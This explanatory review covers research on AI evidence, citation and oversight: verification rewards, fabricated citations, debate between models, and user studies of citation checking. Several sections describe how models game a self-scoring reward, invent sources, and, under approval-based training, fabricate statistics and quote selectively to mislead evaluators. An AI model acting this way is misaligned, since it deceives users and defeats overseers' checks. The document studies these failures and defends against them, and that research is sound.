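A developer who wants a better verifier than a word list may be tempted to use the model being trained, because then no separate verifier has to be built. *SEEK-VAU* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that looks for unusual events in videos, such as robberies. The model inspects parts of the video, selects up to three clips as evidence and labels the clip that shows the decisive moment as the "trigger". It also reports its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the clips support its conclusion.

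Half of the reward depends on whether the model correctly identifies the event, its timing and other details. The other half comes from three scores based on the model's own confidence. The first is 1 if its confidence in the selected clips is at least 0.5. The second is its confidence in the smallest set of clips that still reaches 0.5, reduced for each extra clip. The third is how far its confidence falls when software removes the trigger clip.

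A model could earn full marks on all three scores without looking at the clip. It would select one clip, label it the trigger, and report a confidence of 1 with the clip and 0 without it. Requiring the answer to be correct doesn't prevent this, because a model can identify a robbery correctly and still approve any clip it selects.

The researchers acknowledged this risk and audited the trained model on 100 videos. Three people judged whether the evidence was sufficient, without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts matched the majority verdict 78.4% of the time, compared with 81.1% for Gemini, which had no part in the evidence reward. When the researchers swapped the evidence, the model wrongly accepted 9.8% of the substitutes and Gemini accepted 7.6%.

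The model had not learned the all-or-nothing strategy either. Its confidence fell by an average of 0.22 when the trigger clip was removed and by 0.11 in a control removal, whereas that strategy would have produced a fall of 1. But the audit has no figures from before this training, so we can't tell whether the reward made the model more lenient towards its own evidence.

Comparing the model's evidence with clips that people had marked as evidence gives an independent measure of quality. Having the model check its evidence before answering, with no reward for passing the check, raised a score that combines precision and recall from 29.1 to 41.6. Adding the first confidence score to the reward raised it only to 42.0, and adding all three raised it to 43.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from the checking step, which a developer can keep without rewarding the model for approving its own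 evidence.

### Inventing a region because the format demands one

A required format can encourage false evidence. Suppose a model must decide whether a photograph is AI-generated and draw a box around a flaw whenever it answers "fake". If it recognizes a fake from the overall texture, it has no single flaw to mark and has to invent one. *Defake-o3* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the model describe the image in general terms and leave the list of boxes empty.

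Allowing a model to list no flaws doesn't by itself stop it from inventing them. To create training examples, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which images were fake and asked it to find the flaws, with the option of marking none. Three people then judged whether each description matched the contents of its box and whether the flaw was specific to AI-generated images. By majority vote, they rejected 25% of the proposed flaws. Some rejected descriptions called normal hands deformed, and others cited smooth skin, which retouched photographs also have.

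The researchers used these judgments to train a separate verifier, which gives each box a score s between 0 and 1. The model loses 1 point for every box that scores below 0.5. Any other box is worth (s − 0.5)/0.5 points, but only the two best boxes count, and the second counts for half. If three boxes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 − 1 = 0, the same as for an empty list. Leaving out the third box raises the total to 1.

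Under this part of the reward, a box is worth adding only if it is more likely than not to be valid. The other half of the evidence reward measures how well the boxes and descriptions match reference examples. That half can't fall below zero, so it gives the model no reason to leave the list empty.

Training with both the matching reward and the learned verifier raised the average overlap between the model's boxes and the reference boxes to 0.31, from 0.25 with the matching reward alone. Training with the verifier alone gave an overlap of only 0.20, so the verifier was not a substitute for reference evidence.

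Removing the rejected flaws from the training examples also made the model less likely to call real photographs fake. On a test with newer image generators, its accuracy on real photographs rose from 83.6% to 88.3%, while its accuracy on fakes fell from 91.6% to 90.4%. Deng and colleagues did not test a version that had to draw a box for every fake, so their results don't show how much the empty list contributes.

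### Inventing sources

A made-up reference can look as convincing as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. If raters reward answers that appear well sourced, training could teach models to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a pre-registered study whose predictions and planned analysis were recorded before the data existed.

Naboulsi compared open models from three families, each at four stages of training, for a total of twelve versions. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by having it imitate example answers, then by training it on preferences between answers, and often by further reinforcement learning.

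Each version answered 900 questions about US federal law, medicine and other academic subjects. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no real source to cite. Every question came with four prompts: one was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one included the instruction that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer but did not mention sources. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search examined those the software could not confirm.

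| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Fabrication rises through post-training, most steeply for obscure sources | It rose sharply, but no more steeply for obscure sources than for well-known ones |
| Asking for citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | Supported |
| A simple classifier can detect fabricated citations from a model's internal activity | Not tested on the planned 70-billion-parameter model, with mixed results on an 8-billion one |
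| A judge that sees only surface features of citations prefers post-trained answers | Supported, in 86% of pairs |

The test of the second prediction produced the clearest result. When asked for citations, post-trained models fabricated at least one in an estimated 74% of answers, up from 34% without the request. Asking for a long answer raised the share only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain most of the increase. In base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to 1%, but these models often ignored the request and cited nothing. When Naboulsi added three more models, the share rose in one base model too, from 48% to 72%.

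An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was, so answers with more citations had more chances to be counted that way. In the larger set of models, adjusting for the number of citations greatly reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The judge in the fourth prediction also mostly rewarded quantity. It had learned to tell post-trained answers from base ones without checking whether any source existed. Its results therefore show what a careless reward could favour, but not what these models' developers rewarded.

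The failed part of the first prediction was meant to distinguish two explanations for why models invent sources. If they do so only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly whether a source is obscure or doesn't exist. Naboulsi expected that a reward for looking well sourced would have its largest effect on questions about obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't produce it. Fabrication on these questions rose from 5% in base models to 57% at the final stage, but not significantly more steeply than on questions about well-known sources. With fifteen models, the rise was slightly less steep.

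The timing also fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation, because much of the rise in fabrication came in the first stage of post-training, when models imitate examples and receive no reward. After that stage, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of base models. They reached 17 times after preference training and did not rise further in the final stage. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including ones they couldn't follow honestly.

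For the third prediction, a classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at detecting fabricated citations, but one trained on citations reached an AUROC of 0.89 on new questions. The model's activity therefore differs between real and fabricated citations, though this doesn't establish that the model knows which ones are fake.

Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, which this study did not do.

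Developers can reduce fabrication without knowing its cause. When the prompt included an instruction to prefer uncertainty to a wrong citation, only 32% of all answers cited anything, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt, so at most 32% could contain a fabricated source. A stricter method is to have software reject any source it can't find. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a small model that identifies the paper a passage should cite, choosing only from papers it has retrieved that also appear in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. The model can still choose the wrong paper, and systems that quote sources can still choose genuine quotations selectively.

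### Penalizing an admission

Penalizing a model for admitting that an answer came from memory may also teach it to attach a plausible citation and keep answering from memory. A support check would miss this whenever the cited source agrees with the answer, and developers would lose the admission that could have revealed it.

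## Accurate quotes that mislead and the value of opposing evidence

A model that quotes its sources word for word can still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the council's file on the footbridge contains this note:

"Engineers tested the Aldmoor footbridge in March and declared it safe for large crowds. In June they withdrew that finding because one of their gauges had been faulty."

A model writes, "The footbridge is safe for large crowds," and quotes the first sentence of the note. That sentence is true, because the engineers did declare the bridge safe in March. A text search finds the quotation in the note, and an entailment checker given only the quotation classifies it as supporting the claim. Both checks pass even though the note's next sentence removes the basis for the claim.

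A counterfactual test might not reveal the problem either. If a tester changed "safe" to "unsafe" in the first sentence, the model might change its answer, which would show that it relied on the sentence it quoted. Deleting the second sentence would be more informative, because an unchanged answer would suggest that the model had ignored the withdrawal. But the tester would have to know about that sentence first.

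A checker that reads the surrounding text can catch this omission, but GopherCite's reward model could not because it was given only the quotation. If the engineers had withdrawn their finding in a separate letter, a checker would have to search the whole file to find it. An uncited letter would not affect ALCE's citation recall. That metric also gives a score of 0 both to a claim that the cited passages contradict and to one that they never mention.

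### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval can make misleading evidence more convincing. The study used Llama 2 7B and QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The model chose one of two answers to each question and wrote an argument for it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to a reward model's prediction of human approval.

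The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments people made about similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on users' preferences between chatbot responses. To test the results, the researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right.

| Reward model learned from | Evaluators' error rate, before / after training | Wrong answers accepted, before / after training |
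|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training. Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the model was hardly more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

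The model invented evidence even before this training, but some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. After the training, it defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The models also selected real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these caused trouble even for evaluators who checked the passage.

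A quotation check would catch invented quotations but not selective ones. A developer who added that check but kept rewarding the model for winning approval might push it from inventing evidence towards quoting real evidence selectively. Wen and colleagues described examples of both invented and selective evidence but didn't count them, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the errors.

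When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The study tested an old, small model and hurried readers, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems or careful checking.

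### Showing readers the contradicting sentence

A system can also show readers the evidence against a claim. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 people, who read short answers beside the source documents and decided whether each sentence was fit to cite as written. The sources contained only supporting evidence for 15 of the 35 sentences, and both supporting and contradicting evidence for the other 20.

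Each participant used three displays for different answers. One showed the documents without highlighting. In another, clicking a sentence highlighted the supporting evidence in green, and the third also highlighted contradicting evidence in red. The highlights came from human annotators, so the experiment tested the displays without errors from an automatic system.

| Display | Correct on contradicted sentences | Correct on supported sentences | Seconds per answer |
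|---|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 27.9% | 73.0% | 114 |
| Supporting evidence | 23.4% | 77.6% | 91 |
| Supporting and contradicting evidence | 51.9% | 85.8% | 117 |

Showing participants both supporting and opposing evidence more than doubled their accuracy on contradicted sentences compared with showing support alone. Their accuracy on supported sentences was also higher, so they weren't simply rejecting everything, though this second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

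Highlighting only the supporting sentences saved time but did not help people find contradictions. Chu and colleagues suggest that readers may take the highlighted sentences for the complete evidence and stop looking. Accuracy on contradicted sentences was 4.5 percentage points lower than with the documents alone, but a difference that small could easily be chance in a study of this size, so it is only weak evidence that supporting highlights do harm. The experiment does give good evidence that highlighting contradictions helps.

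Even with the red highlights, participants accepted almost half of the contradicted sentences. Some may have seen the conflict and trusted the supporting source more. That still counted as an error under the study's rule that any contradiction made a sentence unfit to cite as written.

The contradictions were also mostly artificial. In the 700 answers the researchers drew on, annotators found 4,565 supporting sentence pairs but only 94 contradicting ones. They then wrote 3,246 more contradictions and added them to the sources. Readers of ordinary answers would probably see red highlights much less often, which might make them pay more or less attention to them.

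Finding contradictions automatically is harder than finding support. The sentence "In June they withdrew that finding" doesn't mention the footbridge or crowds, so a checker that compares it with the claim without the surrounding text may label it irrelevant. The researchers' system, eTracer, reads the whole answer and all the source sentences together before labelling each pair. It found 18 of the 24 natural contradictions in its test set. A version trained the same way but given each pair separately found one, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, found eight.

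### Debate with verified quotations

In a debate, an opponent looks for the contrary evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions from QuALITY about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. Software marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched the story, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

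For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and responds to questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often human and model judges chose the right answer from two options.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
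| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Human judges did nearly as well after a debate as people who could read the story. The researchers estimated the readers' performance from an earlier study of similar questions instead of testing it themselves.

An experiment with model judges tested quotations and arguments separately. Showing the judges only the arguments lowered their accuracy, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Their accuracy was higher with only the quotations than with both. The evidence helped the judges more than the debaters' explanations of it, which gave the wrong side more room to persuade.

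Having an opponent also helped human judges, who chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, where no one argued the other side. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to help its case and avoided those that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was withholding it.

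*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position. But developers don't normally assign their models a wrong answer half the time.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions, using only models as judges. On three tasks with a hidden article, most judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than with the question alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article.

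They also let the model choose which answer to defend. On the tasks with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time. An opponent made judges much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Because right answers were so common, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

The trade-off is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of questions the model answers correctly, L the accuracy a judge loses on those questions because of the opponent, and G the accuracy the judge gains on the others. The opponent raises overall accuracy only if

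(1 − a) × G > a × L

When a is 0.88, G must be more than 7.3 times L. If adding an opponent loses 3 percentage points on right answers, it must gain at least 22 on wrong ones to break even. An opponent that falls short of this may still be worthwhile if accepting a false report does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

### What newer studies add

Newer studies have tested debate on questions more like those people disagree about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 claims raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

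*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and consultancy on claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debaters had no privileged source to quote from, which may be one reason the judges finished so far below the 88% in the story experiment.

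The results for model judges were mixed. When the judges were not primed with a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences, based on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic was present. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

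An opponent may also reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues found in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's highest accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

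The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. The experiment didn't involve quoting documents, so it doesn't show whether an opponent would stop a model from learning to quote selectively.

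### When an opponent exposes an omission

In the footbridge case, an opponent only has to quote the next sentence. The judge then sees that the engineers withdrew their finding, even without access to the file. The opponent can do this because it has the whole note, recognizes the sentence that matters, and can quote it in a form that software can verify. The judge also has to understand how the two quotations relate.

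An opponent that has the source can still miss the passage it needs. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate that human judges got wrong and assigned one or more causes to each. In 67% of these debates, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often it failed to quote a sentence in the story that clearly proved its case or refuted its opponent. Some debaters repeated old quotations instead of looking for new ones.

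A judge who can't read the source can't tell when both debaters leave out the same thing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, an earlier study that used human debaters, acknowledges that debate may not bring out everything the debaters know. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same passages, so a different model or a separate search for contradictions might find more. Neither approach will help if the withdrawal letter is missing from the files both debaters received.

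Some answers are hard to prove with quotations. For example, a debater arguing that a report's overall tone expresses doubt may have only mild sentences to quote, while the other side can quote one confident sentence. This difficulty contributed to 26% of the mistaken debates, and in 14% of them the right answer required a large inference from the text.

The right quotation also doesn't help if the judge overlooks it or can't weigh it. Judges misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the debates they decided wrongly. Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in 12 logic debates that their strongest model judge got wrong. The judge made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

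Presentation can sway judges even when the facts stay the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. The debaters were told to use only facts from the story. When the researchers altered how one side argued, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. They used only alterations that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary differences in style may have less effect.

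Weighing quotations can also require knowledge that neither quotation contains. Suppose one debater accurately quotes an engineer who calls the footbridge safe, and the other accurately quotes one who calls it unsafe. The judge needs to know which inspection came later, what each engineer examined and whether anyone has made repairs since. Dates and surrounding text would answer some of these questions, but a judge without engineering knowledge may still be unable to decide.

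Hiding the source is useful in an experiment because it simulates an overseer who knows less than the model. In everyday use, though, the reader can often open the document, so a system could show the quotation in context beside the strongest opposing passage found by a separate search.

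## What checking costs readers and how much it catches

The few experiments that have tracked whether readers follow pointers suggest they seldom do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had 12 undergraduates question nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers gave no instructions about references and logged how often the students hovered over or clicked them. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the chatbots above 4 out of 5, including some chatbots whose references the researchers had scored poorly.

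Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but a larger experiment found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. The researchers counted a citation as checked if someone hovered over it, which revealed its web address. Even by that generous measure, people checked 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any.

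People still trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, though five citations raised trust no more than one did. Some participants saw random citations, which were links the system had found for other people's questions. According to the abstract, these also raised trust, but the detailed results are less clear-cut. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and those who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than an uncited one (7.55 against 7.73). Any increase in trust from random citations must therefore have come mainly from people who didn't check them.

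The chatbot wrote each answer without the cited pages, and software then searched Google for pages on the same subject, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers.

### How links can raise trust and still expose errors

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that sources make people less likely to accept wrong answers. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

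| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links to three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links on their own helped with both kinds of answer, while explanations made people agree more often whether Theta was right or wrong. (With no help at all, people preferred the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

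Most of these people (189 of 308) never clicked a link either. When people did click, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't, and spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). People chose whether to click, so the difference in rejection rates may partly reflect that more careful people were more likely to do so.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, separate skepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer and did not record whether it was right, while Kim and colleagues asked people to commit to an answer. Kim's participants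 also thought wrong answers were better justified with links (3.9 out of 7) than without (2.8), but they agreed with wrong answers less often when links were included.

The quality of the links also differed. Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant pages, most of which seemed accurate, so a reader who opened one could find that it contradicted the answer. In comments afterwards, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when it conflicted with its sources. Readers can't check an answer this way with a random link. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken links might even increase reliance on wrong answers. The links in everyday products are probably better than those in one experiment and worse than those in the other, since audits have found that many of these products' citations support the claim and many don't.

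### Highlighting the evidence

Readers may check more carefully if the system takes them straight to the evidence. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat each question with its key facts marked, then mark the places in the answer that used those facts. Software turned the marks into matching coloured highlights. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was right. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same kind of answer without them.

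*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a browser extension that highlights evidence in the source itself. When a user clicks a reference in its answer, the page scrolls to the highlighted passage or to a box drawn on a map or image. It can also carry out a task across several websites and show the evidence for each step. Ninety-two students each judged eight of its responses, four with these features and four without.

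| Study and display | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoT, no highlights | 78.8% | 72.2% | 62 |
| HoT, highlights | 84.5% | 54.8% | 47 |
| PageGuide, no highlights | 71% | 60% | 82 (right), 76 (wrong) |
| PageGuide, highlights | 86% | 70% | 71 (right), 77 (wrong) |

HoT's highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but the students accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. The researchers point out that models are usually right, so the highlights should still raise overall accuracy. By their figures, they do if more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 90% are right, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, but readers accept over 60% more errors. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

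PageGuide's highlights helped people judge both right and wrong answers more accurately. People confirmed right answers 11 seconds faster but took just as long on wrong ones. The reported average time for all answers fell from 73 to 67 seconds. But both overall averages are lower than the times for either right or wrong answers, so the figures can't all describe the same trials.

Some of PageGuide's benefit came from showing people evidence they could not otherwise see. Without the highlights, 15% of participants reported that they could not confirm what the system had done. One wrote that they could "only see the output". On tasks where people had to find information on a single long page, accuracy rose only from 53% to 62%, and guessing would have got about half of these right. People searched those pages less, selecting text 1.2 times on average instead of 4.2, but many still reached the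 wrong verdict.

The position of the highlights may explain why HoT's made errors harder to catch and PageGuide's did not, though nobody has compared the two designs directly. HoT links the answer to facts in the question, but a faulty calculation can use the right facts. A reader who sees that every fact has a matching colour may not check the arithmetic. PageGuide takes the reader to a place on the page where they may see that the evidence contradicts a wrong answer.

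### Passages, explanations and whole documents

A system could also show a few relevant passages, or have a model explain why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared both with giving people the whole document. They had a model extract details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about conservation research. They then replaced some with plausible false ones, so that 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

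The researchers divided 162 people into three equal groups and asked them to say whether each answer was correct. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most significant words with the answer, and the last saw an explanation written by a language model.

The study reports overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, and from these we can estimate how many errors each group caught. Accepting a right answer counts towards both figures, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. If w is the share of wrong answers that people caught, then

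accuracy − acceptance = 0.3w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3(2w − 1)

For the full article, accuracy was 85.7% and acceptance was 71.5%. The difference of 0.142 makes w about 0.74. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
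| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different errors. People with the explanation accepted nearly all the answers, including more than half of the wrong ones. People with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to judge them.

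The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes produced an objection instead. This put the explanations at a disadvantage, and a model asked to look for mistakes might have helped people more. The results also describe only people who looked at the evidence, because the researchers excluded articles for which participants mostly hadn't opened it.

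An older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found the same weakness in explanations. People took about 1 minute to judge a claim with ChatGPT's explanation and 2.5 minutes with ten retrieved passages, and were about equally accurate overall. But when the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 54% for people who had the passages.

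### Showing how the model calculated a number

A number that a model has calculated may not appear in any passage, so the pointer has to lead to the calculation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), Law, Li and colleagues describe a chatbot they built to do this for records of visits to a shopping website. A small panel lists the steps behind each number, such as selecting visitors from South Africa who used a phone and then counting how many reached the checkout.

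Two experiments tested the panel, with 90 people in each. Each person rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The statements came with no explanation, with the computer code behind the figures, or with the panel. All ten statements were right in experiment 1, and four were wrong in experiment 2.

| Display | Experiment 1, right statements | Experiment 2, right statements | Experiment 2, wrong statements |
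|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel with steps | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Experiment 1 had no errors to find, so it can't show whether the panel improved people's judgment or just made them more trusting. In experiment 2, people who saw the panel rated wrong statements far lower than the others did. But their display also marked each wrong figure, and the step that conflicted with it, in red. The researchers had prepared these marks in advance, so they were always right. The result shows that people will believe an accurate error detector, but not whether they would find the errors from the steps alone.

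One of the wrong statements shows how the steps might help. The statement was that 45% of visits from people aged 45 to 70 came through email, but the calculation covered visitors of all ages. A careful reader could notice that none of the steps selected an age group. To find out how many readers would notice this, someone would have to test the panel without the red marks.

### A budget for checking 40 claims

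PageGuide's results allow a rough estimate of how long it takes to check a whole report. Suppose a model writes a report with 36 right claims and 4 wrong ones, and a reader checks them all. Without highlights, this takes 36 × 82 + 4 × 76 = 3,256 seconds, or about 54 minutes. With highlights, it takes 36 × 71 + 4 × 77 = 2,864 seconds, or about 48 minutes.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
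|---|---|---|
| Time to check all the claims | 54 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Wrong claims accepted (errors missed) | 1.6 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 |
| Right claims rejected (false alarms) | 10.4 of 36 | 5.0 of 36 |
| Share of rejected claims that are really wrong | 19% | 36% |

The highlights save readers six and a half minutes and help them catch 0.4 more errors on average. They also halve the false alarms, which is the larger benefit because someone has to look into every claim the reader rejects. If that takes five minutes per claim, the follow-up work falls from about 64 minutes to 39.

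This estimate assumes that readers would perform as the participants did in the experiment, where half of the responses were wrong. The participants were all students who knew that their job was to check. Readers who expect few errors may be less alert and miss more of them. The estimate also assumes that a claim takes as long to check as one of PageGuide's tasks, some of which spanned several websites, that the pointers are as good as those in the study, and that the reader doesn't tire over 40 claims.

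The choice of highlights also affects checking time and accuracy. With HoT's figures, checking the same 40 claims would take 32 minutes instead of 42, and false alarms would fall from 7.6 to 5.6, but missed errors would rise from 1.1 to 1.8.

Most readers won't check every claim. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked about 10% of citations. A reader with PageGuide's highlights who checks a random 10% of the claims will encounter 0.4 errors on average and catch 0.28. Checking a quarter of the claims would take about 12 minutes and catch 0.7 errors. The extra 0.42 is about as much as the highlights add for someone who checks all 40 claims. A display that gets people to check more claims may therefore help as much as one that makes their checks more accurate.

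### What to put beside the claim

Few people open links, so a system should probably show the supporting passage beside the claim without requiring a click. This is an inference from the low click rates, since none of these experiments compared a visible passage with the same passage behind a link. Ouyang and Narechania found that students hovered over references more often than they clicked them, which suggests that people are more willing to look when it takes less effort.

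The passage should be in the source's own words. In the experiments by Irons and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, people who read a model's explanation worked fastest but were much worse at catching errors. An explanation can still be useful alongside the sources. In the study by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.7. At those rates, the explanation improves readers' overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, but readers also accept more of its wrong answers.

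Readers can also spot a mistake from evidence already on the screen. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is roughly half, not two thirds. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Most people still missed the contradiction, so it would help if software pointed it out, as eTracer does by highlighting conflicting sentences in red.

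*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these features in a tool for reading AI answers about scientific research. The tool splits a sentence into separate claims and shows how many excerpts support or contradict each one. The reader can open the original paper with the excerpt highlighted. Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this tool and ten minutes on another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory.

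An outside expert graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool the students had used. Claims rewritten with the new tool averaged 4.0, and those rewritten with the chatbot averaged 2.9. The students spent the same time with each tool, so they got more out of their reading with the new one. Eight students included both supporting and contradicting evidence in a rewritten claim, six of them with the new tool. The study was small and its participants knew how to read research papers, so other readers might benefit less.

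A general warning that the model can make mistakes takes less effort than any of this but seems to do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a warning did not change how readily medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues found more promise in warnings about the kinds of question a system tends to get wrong, though few studies have tested these.

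### When readers need the whole source

A short passage works best for a claim that depends on one fact. Irons and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups for short answers, such as the location of a study. For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

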